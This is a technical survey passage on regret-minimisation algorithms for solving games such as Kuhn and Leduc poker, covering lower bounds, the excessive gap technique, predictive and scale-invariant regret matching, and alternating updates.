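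In general the lower bound is of order $\Delta\sqrt{L\,T\ln|A_0|}$, where $|A_0|$ is the size of the smallest action set and the leaf count $L$ is the largest number of final sequences that one plan can use. The term $L\ln|A_0|$ matches $\ln|V|$ up to a constant factor when all action sets have the same size and every non-final action leads to at least two possible situations.

Otherwise a logarithmic gap remains, which is what "optimal up to logarithms" refers to. In the example of ten choices in a row, the leaf count is 1, so the lower bound contains $\ln 2 = 0.69$ where the upper bound contains $\ln 1{,}024 = 6.9$. This gap comes from the way the tree is written. If the ten choices become a single choice among 1,024 paths, the strategy set stays the same and the two logarithms agree. For player 1 in Kuhn poker, merging "pass, then fold" and "pass, then call" into single actions raises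 the lower bound's term from $3\ln 2$ to $3\ln 3 = \ln 27$. But merging can't remove differences in the sizes of the action sets, so a better distance function might still have removed a logarithm.

*Tropical Gaussian Anticoncentration*, from November 2026, closes the gap for every tree. In its construction, the opponent keeps all branches of a decision worth exploring and gives each one independent coin-toss payoffs. Where several situations can follow an action, the opponent picks one at random in every round, with probability proportional to the logarithm of the number of plans below it.

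The difficulty is that plans share actions, so their payoffs are correlated. Suppose a player can go left and stop, or go right and face one of two situations with two actions each. This gives 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 plans. Two plans that go right and differ in only one of the two situations earn the same payoff in half of the rounds, so the five plans offer less variety than five independent actions. The paper proves that enough plans always differ sufficiently for every algorithm to have regret of at least a constant times $\Delta\sqrt{T\ln|V|}$ against this opponent. Any distance function whose norm limits all feasible payoff vectors to length 1 must therefore have a ratio of at least the order of $\ln|V|$.

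The theorem requires $T$ to be at least a constant times $\ln^{14}(|V|+1)$. This logarithmic factor is about 21 million for player 1 in three-card Kuhn poker and about $10^{26}$ for player 2 in the 52-card version. For shorter runs, the 2024 bound still applies, but its gap remains.

Both lower bounds are for the worst case over everything outside the player's control, including the deal. With a fair deal, each card's payoffs have a weight of one over the number of cards, and the regret bound for weight-one entropy falls to $0.74\,\Delta\sqrt{T}$ for player 1 and $0.83\,\Delta\sqrt{T}$ for player 2, whatever the size of the pack. The step size must take the deal into account, which the general theorem doesn't do.

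The results also do not cover players who see only the outcomes of their own games. In that setting, Bai and colleagues divide each term of the distance function by the probability that a balanced exploration policy reaches the action. Fan and colleagues knew of no matching pair of bounds for external sampling.

### The excessive gap technique

A lower bound of order $\sqrt{T}$ for arbitrary opponents does not rule out faster methods in self-play, where one program controls both players. The best known of these in the poker literature is the excessive gap technique (EGT), which Yurii Nesterov published in 2005 and whose error shrinks like $1/T$.

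The technique deals with a kink in the problem. A player's best-reply payoff is not a smooth function of the opponent's strategy, because the best reply can jump from one plan to another. EGT smooths it by charging the replying player for moving away from a central strategy. Suppose player 1 chooses $x$ to minimise $x^\top A y$ and player 2 chooses $y$ to maximise it. With smoothing amounts $s_1$ and $s_2$, the two smoothed values are

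$$f(x) = \max_y \big\{x^\top A y - s_2\,d_2(y)\big\}, \qquad \phi(y) = \min_x \big\{x^\top A y + s_1\,d_1(x)\big\},$$

where each distance function has a minimum of zero. Without smoothing, $f(x)$ is never below $\phi(y)$, and the difference between them is the duality gap. Smoothing lowers $f$ and raises $\phi$, so with enough of it the order reverses, and this reversal is the "excessive gap". The algorithm keeps $f(x) \le \phi(y)$ in every iteration. Smoothing changes the values by at most $s_2\Omega_2$ and $s_1\Omega_1$, so the true duality gap is at most $s_1\Omega_1 + s_2\Omega_2$.

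Each iteration multiplies one of the smoothing amounts by $1 - 2/(t+3)$ and moves the strategies just enough to preserve the condition. After $T$ iterations the gap is at most

$$\frac{4\,\|A\|}{T+1}\sqrt{\frac{\Omega_1\,\Omega_2}{\mu_1\,\mu_2}},$$

so the ratio of diameter to strong convexity matters here too. In the $\ell_1$ norm, $\|A\|$ is the largest entry of the payoff matrix. Kroer and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that this can be far below Δ, because the entries include the probabilities of the chance moves. In Kuhn poker it is 1/3, while Δ is 4.

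In Kuhn poker, EGT's bound guarantees a duality gap of 0.01 after about 19,000 iterations with the growing weights and 3,300 with the dilatable global entropy. CFR's basic bound guarantees it only after 46 million, but in Rawat's run CFR first fell below 0.01 after 930 iterations.

### Results in poker

The 2017 paper compared EGT with CFR and CFR+ on versions of Leduc poker with 6, 10, 16 and 30 cards. For the same number of passes over the tree, EGT had a smaller error than both throughout the run. This was surprising because in earlier work by some of the same researchers, CFR had started faster and EGT took longer to overtake it in larger games.

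EGT won only with settings that its theory does not support. The scaling in the theorem made the steps far too small, so Kroer and colleagues tuned it by hand. Their best results also came from weights that violate a strict inequality in their proof.

*Solving Large Sequential Games with the Excessive Gap Technique* reports the larger test, in which Kroer and colleagues used two endgames that Libratus had faced in the last betting round of no-limit hold'em. One starts with 2,100 dollars in the pot and has 176 million leaves, and the other starts with 3,750 dollars and has 54 million. All the algorithms ran on a graphics processor. The target was a duality gap of one thousandth of a big blind, or ten cents, per hand.

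The fastest version of EGT used aggressive steps. At each step, it tries to shrink the smoothing by the same large factor, checks that the excessive gap condition still holds, and takes a smaller step only if it doesn't. The table gives approximate results for the smaller endgame.

| Algorithm | Iterations to reach the target | Payoff vectors per iteration |
|---|---|---|
| CFR+ | 400 | 2 |
| EGT, aggressive steps | 400 | at least 4 |
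| EGT | 3,000 | 3 |
| CFR with regret matching | 3,000 | 2 |
| CFR with RM+, equal-weight average | 3,000 | 2 |

CFR+ and aggressive EGT also took about 400 iterations each in the larger endgame, where ordinary EGT was the slowest of the five algorithms. Computing payoff vectors takes most of the time, so counting them is a fairer comparison than counting iterations. CFR+ needed about 800 payoff vectors in either endgame, and aggressive EGT about 1,800. Aggressive EGT, the best version of EGT, was faster than CFR with regret matching or RM+ but needed a little over twice as many payoff vectors as CFR+.

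Methods with better bounds than CFR often lose to it, and the clearest reason in these experiments is that the bounds for CFR are much looser than those for EGT. Every CFR variant converged faster than its theory predicts, and CFR+ did so by the widest margin. EGT also computes more payoff vectors per iteration, partly to check the excessive gap condition. CFR can save work by pruning, which the 2017 comparison did not count, although Kroer and colleagues noted in that paper that pruning had also worked for EGT in experiments. CFR had benefited from over a decade of refinement, while the first-order methods were harder to implement and had run only on small and medium-sized games.

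EGT's guarantee still has some practical value at high precision, because CFR+ began to slow towards the end of the run on the smaller endgame, whereas EGT's error must keep shrinking at least as fast as $1/T$. Better distance functions also help in practice. Farina and colleagues found that the dilatable global entropy needed much less smoothing than dilated entropy, which allowed larger steps.

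EGT's initial smoothing and mirror descent's step size must still be tuned to each game's payoffs. Kroer and colleagues set the initial smoothing by hand in 2017, and in 2018 they suspected that a better value would have made ordinary EGT outperform both slower versions of CFR. CFR+ ran on every game without any such setting.

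## Prediction and algorithms that need not know the payoff scale

The excessive gap technique reduces the error at a rate of $1/T$, but one program has to coordinate both players. Two independent regret minimisers can reach the same rate in self-play if each predicts its next payoff vector. The last payoff vector is a good prediction because the payoffs change slowly when the opponent's strategy does. The first predictive algorithms need a step size matched to Δ, as mirror descent does. Later ones compute their step size from the payoffs as they go, as regret matching also does.

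### Guessing the next payoff vector

Optimistic mirror descent keeps a base strategy $z^t$ in addition to the strategy $x^t$ it plays. In round $t$ it takes a mirror descent step from $z^{t-1}$ using a guess $m^t$ of the payoff vector, and plays the result $x^t$. When the real payoff vector $u^t$ arrives, it repeats the step from $z^{t-1}$ with $u^t$ to get $z^t$. The usual guess is $m^t = u^{t-1}$. With Euclidean distance, and away from the edge of the strategy set, this amounts to adding up all past payoff vectors and counting the last one twice.

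To bound the regret against a fixed strategy $x$, split each round into three parts:

$$\langle u^t, x - x^t\rangle = \langle u^t - m^t, z^t - x^t\rangle + \langle m^t, z^t - x^t\rangle + \langle u^t, x - z^t\rangle.$$

The first part is the cost of a wrong guess. The strategies $x^t$ and $z^t$ come from the same starting point and differ only because $m^t$ and $u^t$ differ, so their distance is at most $\eta\|u^t - m^t\|_*$ and the first part is at most $\eta\|u^t - m^t\|_*^2$. For the other two parts, the optimality inequality from the mirror descent proof applies once to each step. Added together and multiplied by η, they are at most

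$$D(x\,\|\,z^{t-1}) - D(x\,\|\,z^t) - D(x^t\,\|\,z^{t-1}) - D(z^t\,\|\,x^t).$$

The first two distances telescope over the rounds, as before. The last two measure how far the player moved, and the proof for ordinary mirror descent uses up its movement term to pay for the reaction to the payoffs. Here the guess has already paid for most of that reaction, so the movement terms survive. Syrgkanis, Luo and colleagues (2015), in *Fast Convergence of Regularized Learning in Games*, write the result as

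$$R^T \le \frac{\Omega}{\eta} + \eta\sum_{t=1}^T \|u^t - u^{t-1}\|_*^2 - \frac{1}{8\eta}\sum_{t=1}^T \|x^t - x^{t-1}\|^2$$

for a distance-generating function with modulus 1. They call a bound of this form RVU, short for "regret bounded by variation in utilities". An optimistic version of follow-the-regularised-leader satisfies it too, with $1/(4\eta)$ in the last term.

### Why the summed regret stays constant

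In a zero-sum game given as a table, one player's payoffs change only when the other player moves. Shifting a probability $p$ from one of the opponent's actions to another changes any payoff by at most $p\Delta$ and the opponent's strategy by $2p$ in the $\ell_1$ norm. No entry of player 1's payoff vector therefore changes by more than $\frac{\Delta}{2}\|y^t - y^{t-1}\|_1$, where $y^t$ is player 2's strategy. The same holds with the players exchanged. Adding the two regret bounds gives

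$$R_1^T + R_2^T \le \frac{\Omega_1 + \Omega_2}{\eta} + \Big(\frac{\eta\Delta^2}{4} - \frac{1}{8\eta}\Big)\sum_t \Big(\|x^t - x^{t-1}\|_1^2 + \|y^t - y^{t-1}\|_1^2\Big),$$

plus a small one-off cost for the first round, which has no earlier payoffs to go by. If $\eta \le 1/(\sqrt2\,\Delta)$, the large bracket is not positive and the sum over rounds drops out. Each player's movement hurts the other player's guesses, but the bound credits the mover with at least as much. With the largest permitted step, the summed regret is at most $\sqrt2\,\Delta\,(\Omega_1 + \Omega_2)$ plus the first-round cost, however long the players continue, and the duality gap of the average strategies is at most that constant divided by $T$.

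For optimistic Hedge on the table of complete plans for Kuhn poker, $\Omega_1 = \ln 27$ and $\Omega_2 = \ln 64$. With Δ = 4, the summed regret is at most 43.6, so about 4,400 rounds guarantee a gap of at most 0.01. Hedge without prediction needs about 1.2 million rounds for the same guarantee.

The user still has to supply Δ, and the constant still grows in proportion to it. A wrong value also does more harm than in ordinary mirror descent, where errors in either direction are equally harmful. Assuming a range ten times too wide multiplies the constant by about ten. Assuming a range that is too narrow makes the bracket positive, which adds a term to the bound that can grow in proportion to $T$.

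Syrgkanis and colleagues state the theorem for $n$ players with payoffs between 0 and 1. With a step of $1/(\sqrt8\,(n-1))$, the sum of the players' regrets is at most $\sqrt8\,n(n-1)\,\Omega$. The players can use different algorithms, as long as each satisfies an RVU bound with suitable constants. If the step shrinks with the length of the run, each player's regret grows at most like $T^{1/4}$. Against an opponent who doesn't learn in this way, a wrapper keeps the regret near the usual $\sqrt T$. The wrapper tracks the total variation of the payoffs, and whenever the variation passes a limit, it lowers the step and doubles the limit.

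### The sequence-form version

The argument needs only a payoff that is linear in each player's strategy, so it also applies to the sequence form. In 2019, Farina and colleagues ran the optimistic methods over the sequence-form polytope with dilated distance functions. The operator norm $\|A\|$ of the payoff matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector, replaces Δ. With a step size of $1/(2\|A\|)$, optimistic follow-the-regularised-leader has a gap of at most $4\,\Omega\,\|A\|/T$.

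In Kuhn poker, $\|A\|$ is about 0.66 in the Euclidean norm. In the variant where player 2 wins 40 units by calling the Jack's bluff with the King, one entry of $A$ has absolute value 40/6, so $\|A\|$ is at least about 6.7. The guarantee gets about ten times worse, in line with the rise of Δ from 4 to 42.

The tests used the dilated Euclidean function, with step sizes chosen separately for each game. On Kuhn poker and a game with two actions per player, the last strategies of the optimistic methods had a duality gap up to twelve orders of magnitude smaller than that of the average strategies from CFR and CFR+. In the two-action game, which has payoffs 5, −1, 0 and 1, the gap of CFR+ shrank only like $T^{-0.74}$. CFR+ was faster than the optimistic methods in a ten-card version of Leduc poker, which has 911 sequences per player.

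When Farina and colleagues measured the players' summed regret in Leduc poker instead of the gap, the optimistic method did better. The two results are compatible because the summed regret equals $T$ times the gap only with plain averages and simultaneous updates. CFR+ uses linear averages and updates the players in turn, and its gap was far smaller than its regret would suggest.

### Regret matching as gradient descent

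Recall that RM+ keeps non-negative totals $Q^t$ and plays $x^{t+1}$ in proportion to them. Let $\ell$ be the sum of the entries of $Q^{t-1}$, so that $Q^{t-1} = \ell\,x^t$. Dividing the update of the totals by $\ell$ gives

$$\frac{Q^t}{\ell} = \Big[x^t + \frac{1}{\ell}\big(u^t - \langle u^t, x^t\rangle\mathbf 1\big)\Big]^+.$$

This is a gradient step from the current strategy with step size $1/\ell$. Gradient descent on the simplex would then subtract a constant from every entry, chosen so that the positive parts sum to 1. RM+ instead subtracts the payoff just earned, sets negative entries to zero and rescales the result to sum to 1. For example, if the totals are 3 and 1 and the payoffs are 0 and 4, the step size is 1/4. Gradient descent then moves from (0.75, 0.25) to (0.25, 0.75), while RM+ moves to (0.33, 0.67).

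The step size adjusts to the payoffs. As in the regret bound for RM+, the Euclidean length of the totals after $T$ rounds is at most $\Delta\sqrt{|A|\,T}$, and the sum of their entries is at most $\sqrt{|A|}$ times that length. Up to a factor that depends only on $|A|$, the step is therefore never smaller than the best fixed step against an arbitrary opponent, which is proportional to $1/(\Delta\sqrt T)$. Multiplying all payoffs by a positive constant divides the step by the same constant, which is why regret matching is scale-invariant.

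Mirror descent can also reproduce RM+ exactly. *Faster Game Solving via Predictive Blackwell Approachability* (Farina, Kroer and Sandholm, 2020) applies mirror descent to a vector $\theta$ with non-negative entries, using the regret vectors $r^t$ as payoffs, and plays $\theta$ divided by the sum of its entries. With Euclidean distance the update is $\theta \leftarrow [\theta + \eta r^t]^+$, which is RM+ with every total multiplied by $\eta$. The division removes $\eta$, so every step size produces the same play. The same construction with follow-the-regularised-leader, which adds up the regret vectors before removing the negative entries, gives plain regret matching. In Blackwell's terms, $\theta$ is the direction of the half-space into which the player forces the next payoff.

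The missing step size also simplifies the regret bound. Mirror descent has a bound of the form $\frac{1}{2\eta} + \eta S$, where $S$ is a sum of squares. Since the play is the same for every $\eta$, the bound holds for every $\eta$, and the user gets the smallest bound, $\sqrt{2S}$, without having to find the $\eta$ that achieves it.

### Predictive RM+

Predictive RM+ follows from the same construction with optimistic mirror descent. Using the last regret vector as the guess, it plays

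$$x^t \propto \big[Q^{t-1} + r^{t-1}\big]^+, \qquad Q^t = \big[Q^{t-1} + r^t\big]^+,$$

and its regret is at most $\sqrt{2\sum_t \|r^t - r^{t-1}\|^2}$. Against an arbitrary opponent this is at most 2.8 times the bound for regret matching. If the regret vectors settle down, it is much smaller.

Farina and colleagues used predictive RM+ at every information set, updated the players in turn and weighted round $t$ by $t^2$ in the average. They compared this algorithm, PCFR+, with CFR+, linear CFR and discounted CFR on 18 games. In Battleship and a pursuit game, PCFR+ led by three to six orders of magnitude after 500 iterations and by about ten orders after 2,000. In Goofspiel it led by half to one order of magnitude. PCFR+ was the fastest in Kuhn poker and matched discounted CFR in Liar's Dice.

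By contrast, Discounted CFR was fastest in the two larger poker games tested, Leduc poker and a last-round endgame from a match that Libratus played. In the endgame, PCFR+ did about as well as CFR+. Farina and colleagues link these results to the quality of the guesses, whose average error was about $10^{-5}$ in Goofspiel and about $10^{-3}$ in the poker endgame. These errors are in each game's own payoff units, so they support the explanation only loosely.

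### A game on which prediction slows down

Good results on benchmarks left open whether predictive RM+ always converges faster than $1/\sqrt T$. Farina, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2023), in *Regret Matching+*, answered with a game that has three actions per player. The row player's payoffs are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 & -3 \\ 0 & 3 & -4 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In the game's only equilibrium, the row player chooses the rows with probabilities 1/12, 1/12 and 5/6, the column player chooses the columns with probabilities 1/3, 5/12 and 1/4, and the row player earns 1/4. Both RM+ and predictive RM+ slowed after about 10,000 iterations. Over the last million iterations, the gap of the linear averages shrank like $T^{-0.497}$ for RM+ and $T^{-0.496}$ for predictive RM+.

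Under predictive RM+, the row player's strategy kept jumping back and forth in a regular cycle, while the column player's hardly moved. The row player's regret stayed near zero, but the column player's regret grew almost like $\sqrt T$ because the row player's jumps made the column player's payoffs hard to predict.

The jumps happen because dividing by the sum of the totals magnifies small changes when the totals are small, which corresponds to taking a large step in gradient descent. Suppose the totals are 100 and 50, and the second action's payoff is 3 higher than the first's. The regrets are −1 and 2, and the probability of the first action falls from 0.67 to 0.66. If the totals are 1 and 0.5, the same payoffs reduce that probability to zero.

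Plain RM+ has some protection against this, since each new regret vector is at right angles to the vector of totals $Q^{t-1}$, whose length therefore can never fall. With prediction, the two vectors need not be at right angles, because the player no longer plays in proportion to $Q^{t-1}$. Suppose the totals are 3 and 1 and the last regrets are −2 and 3. Predictive RM+ adds the two vectors and plays in the proportions 1 to 4. If the second action then pays 2.5 more than the first, the new regrets are −2 and 0.5, so the totals become 1 and 1.5 and their squared length drops from 10 to 3.25. A correct guess therefore lowers the player's regret, which raises the step size and makes the next strategies less stable.

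Farina and colleagues proposed two repairs. Stable predictive RM+ restarts from a fixed positive vector whenever all totals fall below it, and smooth predictive RM+ never lets the sum of the totals fall below 1. The smooth version has constant summed regret. On the 3 × 3 game, the repaired algorithms converged at a rate of about $1/T^2$, and on random matrix games, both did about as well as ordinary predictive RM+.

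Both repairs bring back a step size, and the fixed threshold makes the algorithm depend on the unit used to measure payoffs. The problem is worse in game trees. Farina and colleagues studied a related method that approximates a strategy update based on the current round's payoffs, but the step size their theory allows was prohibitively small in games with tens of thousands of sequences.

### Keeping the regret vector from shrinking

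Zhang and colleagues repair predictive RM+ without a threshold. Their algorithm, IREG-PRM+, chooses how to apply the prediction so that the length of the totals stays the same. Given totals $Q$ and a predicted payoff vector $m$, it finds the constant $c$ for which

$$\big\|[Q + m - c\mathbf 1]^+\big\| = \|Q\|,$$

and plays in proportion to $[Q + m - c\mathbf 1]^+$. When the real payoffs $u$ arrive, it adds the regrets for the difference $u - m$ and resets negative totals to zero. These regrets are at right angles to the vector that determined the play, so the length can only grow.

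With the same totals of 3 and 1 and a prediction that the second action's payoff will be 5 higher than the first's, the constant is 2.84 and the vector becomes (0.16, 3.16), again with squared length 10. The player chooses the second action with probability 0.95. The actual difference in payoffs is 2.5, so the new totals are 2.54 and 3.04, with squared length 15.7. Predictive RM+ reduced the squared length to 3.25 with the same payoffs.

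The rule gives the same result as feeding the prediction to plain RM+ in infinitely many tiny portions, playing the strategy reached at the end, and then feeding in the correction $u - m$ in one piece. Each tiny portion rotates the regret vector without changing its length. Because every step is an RM+ update, the RM+ regret bound applies, and only the corrections contribute to its sum of squares.

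This bound also overstates the regret. It assumes that the player met the prediction while moving gradually from the old strategy $\tilde x^t$ to the new one, $x^t$. In fact the player used $x^t$ all along, which does better against the predicted payoffs than the strategies on the way. Zhang and colleagues prove that with $n$ actions the regret is at most

$$\sqrt{\sum_t \|g^t\|^2} \;-\; \frac{1}{2n}\sum_t \|Q^{t-1}\|\;\|x^t - \tilde x^t\|^2,$$

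where $g^t$ is the vector of regrets for the correction in round $t$.

In self-play, each player's prediction is the payoff vector against the opponent's $\tilde y^t$. The prediction error is then proportional to the distance between $y^t$ and $\tilde y^t$. Let $P_1^2$ and $P_2^2$ be the two players' summed squared distances. Apart from constants, the summed regret is at most

$$1 + P_1 + P_2 - \beta\,(P_1^2 + P_2^2),$$

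where β depends on the length of the totals after the first mistake, since the length never falls afterwards. The summed regret in a zero-sum game cannot be negative, and a quadratic term eventually outgrows a linear one, so $P_1$ and $P_2$ stay bounded. Each player's regret is then bounded too, and the gap of the plain average shrinks like $1/T$. The proof never chooses a step size, which is why the algorithm doesn't need Δ.

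With predictions, each iteration needs four payoff vectors instead of two. It is an open question whether IREG-PRM+ keeps its guarantee if it uses the last round's payoffs.

The second algorithm, AdOGD, is ordinary optimistic gradient descent with the step size

$$\eta^t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_{s<t}\|u^s - m^s\|^2}}.$$

The step size depends only on past prediction errors, never increases, and scales inversely with the payoffs. AdOGD has the same $1/T$ guarantee and can use the last payoff vector as its prediction.

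### What changes in a game tree

Inside CFR, each information set has its own learner, and the summed regret of all these learners can be negative. The step that bounded $P_1$ and $P_2$ therefore needs a replacement, which the exact identity provides. Compare each player with their part of an equilibrium. Both together would have earned at least zero by playing it in every round, since each is sure of at least the value of the game, and their actual payoffs sum to zero. By the identity,

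$$\sum_I \pi^{*}(I)\,R(I) \ge 0,$$

where the sum runs over both players' information sets, $R(I)$ is the local regret and $\pi^{*}(I)$ is the probability that the player's own equilibrium choices lead to $I$.

The weighted sum works as well as the plain one if every weight is positive. If some $\pi^{*}(I)$ is zero, the inequality does not bound how much the learner at $I$ changes its strategy. That learner can still change the values of actions higher up the tree, and so disturb learners whose weights are positive. Zhang and colleagues therefore assume that some equilibrium is full-reach, meaning that each player's own choices lead to every one of that player's information sets with positive probability. Under this assumption, CFR with IREG-PRM+ or AdOGD has constant regret, and its average strategies converge at the rate $1/T$. The weights are unknown until the game is solved, but the learners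 don't need them, because a scale-invariant learner plays the same way when its payoffs are multiplied by a positive constant.

Kuhn poker satisfies the condition. In the equilibrium with γ = 0, player 1 always passes first, so player 1's own actions reach all six of their information sets with probability 1, and player 2 acts only once per hand. The condition would fail if every equilibrium avoided some action after which the same player might have to act again, such as a hopeless small bet that invites a raise. Larger poker games probably contain many such actions. Even where the condition holds, the constant includes the inverse of the smallest weight, so an information set that equilibrium play reaches one time in a thousand can make the guarantee a thousand times worse.

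The experiments covered the 3 × 3 game, Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, Liar's Dice, a four-card Goofspiel and a small version of Battleship. Zhang and colleagues compared CFR with IR-PRM+ (the length-preserving rule with or without the extra payoff vectors), AdOGD, predictive RM+ and discounted CFR, counting payoff vectors instead of iterations. No algorithm was best on every game, and AdOGD mostly kept pace with the regret matching methods. Most of the other methods eventually overtook discounted CFR at high precision, except in Leduc poker, where discounted CFR stayed slightly ahead in average strategy. The length-preserving rule takes longer per iteration than predictive RM+, and counting payoff vectors doesn't capture this difference.

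### Regret of order Δ log m without knowing Δ

The constant for AdOGD contains the factor 1/δ, where δ is the length of the shorter of the two players' first payoff vectors. This length can be very small. For example, if winning with rock in rock–paper–scissors pays 1.001 instead of 1 and the opponent plays uniformly, the row player's three actions are worth about 0.0003, 0 and 0. AdOGD then uses a step size of about 3,000 in the next round.

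Tsuchiya and colleagues remove this factor for games in table form. Their algorithm is optimistic Hedge with the step size

$$\eta_i^t = \sqrt{\frac{M_i}{\sum_{s<t}\big(\|g^s - g^{s-1}\|_\infty^2 + \|\ell^s - \ell^{s-1}\|_\infty^2\big)}},$$

where $g^s$ and $\ell^s$ are the payoff vectors of the two players and $M_i$ is the larger of 4 and $\ln(m_i)/2^{3/2}$ for a player with $m_i$ actions. Both players' payoff changes appear in both step sizes. This is no obstacle when one program runs both players, and the paper also gives a version without this exchange of information.

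The step can start out far too large here as well, so the proof has to show that this adds little regret. It splits the run at the moment when the accumulated payoff changes exceed a fixed multiple of Δ². Before that moment, the regret is at most of order Δ, because the bound grows with the square root of the accumulated changes. Afterwards, the step is at most a constant divided by Δ, so the movement terms are large enough to cancel further changes, as they are with a tuned step. The algorithm never has to detect the split, which is used only in the proof.

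Each player's regret is at most $8\Delta\sqrt{5(M+1)M_i}$, where $M$ is the larger of the two $M_i$. This bound is of order $\Delta\log m$ for $m$ actions, and it depends on the payoff range, not the largest absolute payoff. For up to about 82,000 actions, both $M_i$ equal 4 and the bound is 80Δ. The table lists the number of iterations that guarantee a duality gap of 0.01 in Kuhn poker under this bound and the earlier ones.

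| Algorithm | User must supply Δ | Kuhn poker, Δ = 4 | Variant with Δ = 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFR with regret matching, basic bound | no | 46 million | 5.1 billion |
| Hedge over complete plans | yes | 1.2 million | 130 million |
| Optimistic Hedge over complete plans, fixed step | yes | 4,400 | 46,000 |
| Optimistic Hedge over complete plans, adaptive step | no | 64,000 | 670,000 |

The bound is about 15 times as large when Δ is unknown. A payoff range 10.5 times as wide multiplies the values in the first two rows by 110 and those in the last two by 10.5.

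For multiplayer games whose payoffs need not sum to zero, Tsuchiya and colleagues prove a scale-free bound on swap regret, which compares the player's payoff with what it would have earned under any rule for replacing its actions with others. The bound grows with the payoff scale and with $\log T$. The algorithm runs a separate learner for each action, and these learners receive payoffs of different sizes, so the paper adds a rule that shrinks any payoff vector much larger than those seen before.

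### Different scales at different information sets

A single step size may not suit any part of the game tree well, because reach weights can make counterfactual values vary enormously in size within one game. Suppose the payoffs of two actions differ by one unit at each of two information sets, and chance and the opponent lead to the first set with probability 1/3 and to the second with probability 1/100,000. With Euclidean distance and a local step of 1, a player starting from equal probabilities settles on the better action after three rounds at the first set and after 100,000 rounds at the second. Regret matching settles on it after one round at both.

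Chakrabarti, Grand-Clément and Kroer (2024), in *Extensive-Form Game Solving via Blackwell Approachability on Treeplexes*, applied the construction behind regret matching to the whole sequence-form polytope at once. Their algorithm PTB+ needs no step size and converges at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$. A stabilised version converges at a rate of $1/T$ but needs a step size. They compared these algorithms with CFR+ and its predictive version, PCFR+, and linked practical performance to whether an algorithm depends on a step size. Zhang and colleagues credit them with the hypothesis that PCFR+ is fast because it is scale-invariant at each information set.

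AdOGD is the best evidence for the hypothesis. It runs gradient descent with a separate adaptive step size at each information set and performs about as well as PCFR+, whereas earlier gradient methods with one hand-tuned step size did worse than CFR+ in the deeper games. But AdOGD's step sizes also change over time, and either difference could explain the improvement. Testing a method with fixed step sizes matched to each information set's scale would separate the two effects.

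Two facts limit how much scale invariance can explain. Plain regret matching is also scale-invariant, yet it is much slower than RM+. Slow learning at a rarely reached information set also adds little loss while the set remains rare. In the example, the total loss over 100,000 rounds is about a quarter of a unit. Fast learning there matters mainly when the opponent's strategy changes and the set is reached often, or when the user wants very high precision.

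Scale invariance does not protect a learner from one extreme payoff either. In Brown and Sandholm's example with payoffs of 0, 1 and −1,000,000, the length-preserving rule must turn a vector of length 471,404 by one unit per round, so it needs as many rounds as regret matching. AdOGD, starting from uniform play, makes one prediction error of size 1,000,000 in the first round and none afterwards. Its step size therefore stays at one millionth, and it needs about a million rounds to settle on the best action. This is consistent with the theorems, because a constant regret of order Δ is very large when Δ is a million. Linear CFR needs about 970 rounds because it gradually discounts the first one. This may also be why discounted CFR has held its lead in the larger poker games, where early mistakes can lead to very large losses.

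## Alternating updates and the convergence of the last strategy

Most of the guarantees of fast convergence so far assume that both players update at the same time, but poker programs since CFR+ have updated them in turn. Let $x^t$ and $y^t$ be the players' strategies in round $t$ of a game in table form, and let $A$ be player 1's payoff matrix. With simultaneous updates, both players compute their next strategies from $(x^t, y^t)$. With alternating updates, player 1 first computes $x^{t+1}$ using $y^t$, and player 2 then computes $y^{t+1}$ using $x^{t+1}$. Each player needs one payoff vector per round either way.

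In Li and Huang's tests for their October 2026 paper on alternation, RM+ ended with a median duality gap 41 times smaller with alternating updates than with simultaneous ones on 47 matrix games. The gap was 119 times smaller in Kuhn poker and 321 times smaller in Leduc poker, but in liar's dice the factor fell from 8 to 3 as the game got larger.

### Where the usual proof fails

Suppose player 1 chooses up or down and player 2 chooses left or right. Player 2 pays one unit if the choices are up and left, and nothing otherwise. They play (up, left) in odd rounds and (down, right) in even rounds.

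Player 1's learner records payoffs of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Always playing up would have earned the same, so player 1 has no regret. Player 2's learner evaluates each $y^t$ against $x^{t+1}$, so it records left against down and right against up. It never records a loss, so player 2 has no regret either. Yet both average strategies play each action half the time. Player 1 could earn 1/2 against player 2's average by always playing up, and player 2 could lose nothing against player 1's average by always playing right, so the gap is 1/2 however long they play.

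The folk theorem fails here because its proof adds up the two players' payoffs and relies on their cancelling. Here the learners record payoffs from different pairs of strategies. For alternating updates the correct identity is

$$T\,\mathrm{Gap}(\bar x^+, \bar y) = R_1^T + R_2^T - \sum_{t=1}^T (x^{t+1} - x^t)^\top A\,y^t,$$

where $\bar x^+$ averages the strategies $x^2, \dots, x^{T+1}$. The last sum measures how much player 1 gains by each update against the opponent strategy that prompted it. In the example, player 1 abandons up immediately after meeting left, so the sum is $-T/2$.

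Burch, Moravcik and Schmid repaired the proof for CFR+ by showing that RM+ never makes such a move. Let $r^t$ be the regret vector of round $t$ and $Q^t$ the totals after it. Since $r^t$ is at right angles to $Q^{t-1}$, the gain from the update is

$$\langle r^t, x^{t+1}\rangle = \frac{\langle r^t,\, Q^t - Q^{t-1}\rangle}{\text{sum of the entries of } Q^t}.$$

A total rises only if its regret is positive and falls only if its regret is negative, so every term of the inner product is at least zero. In the earlier example, payoffs of 0 and 4 change the totals from 3 and 1 to 2 and 4. The old strategy earns 1 against those payoffs, and the new one earns 8/3.

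The argument extends to game trees through the exact identity for counterfactual regret. By this identity, the gain from switching the whole strategy equals a sum of nonnegative local gains, each weighted by the new strategy's own reach. The identity for the gap also holds when rounds are weighted, including with the linear weights of CFR+. CFR+ therefore keeps its bound of order $\Delta/\sqrt T$ under alternation, but the argument does not explain why CFR+ is so much faster with alternating updates than with simultaneous ones.

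### Is alternation a form of prediction?

Under alternation, player 2 responds to player 1's updated strategy, which a simultaneous learner would have to guess. Alternation may converge quickly because it acts like prediction with a perfect forecast. Li and Huang tested this explanation on games with two actions per player and payoffs $a$, −1, −1 and 1, for 60 values of $a$ up to 4.

In experiments, alternating RM+ ended with a gap 5 to 154 times smaller than a predictive version in which player 2 also learns $x^{t+1}$ before choosing $y^{t+1}$. Both use the same information, but alternating RM+ adds the regret against $x^{t+1}$ to its running totals. The predictive version uses that regret only to choose the next strategy, and its totals record the regret against the older $x^t$.

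The difference comes from the size of the totals. In the predictive version, player 2's totals stayed below 0.01, so each new prediction almost entirely determined the strategy, and player 2 kept jumping between pure strategies. Under alternation, the totals grew to between 37 and 60, so the same payoffs changed the strategy only slightly.

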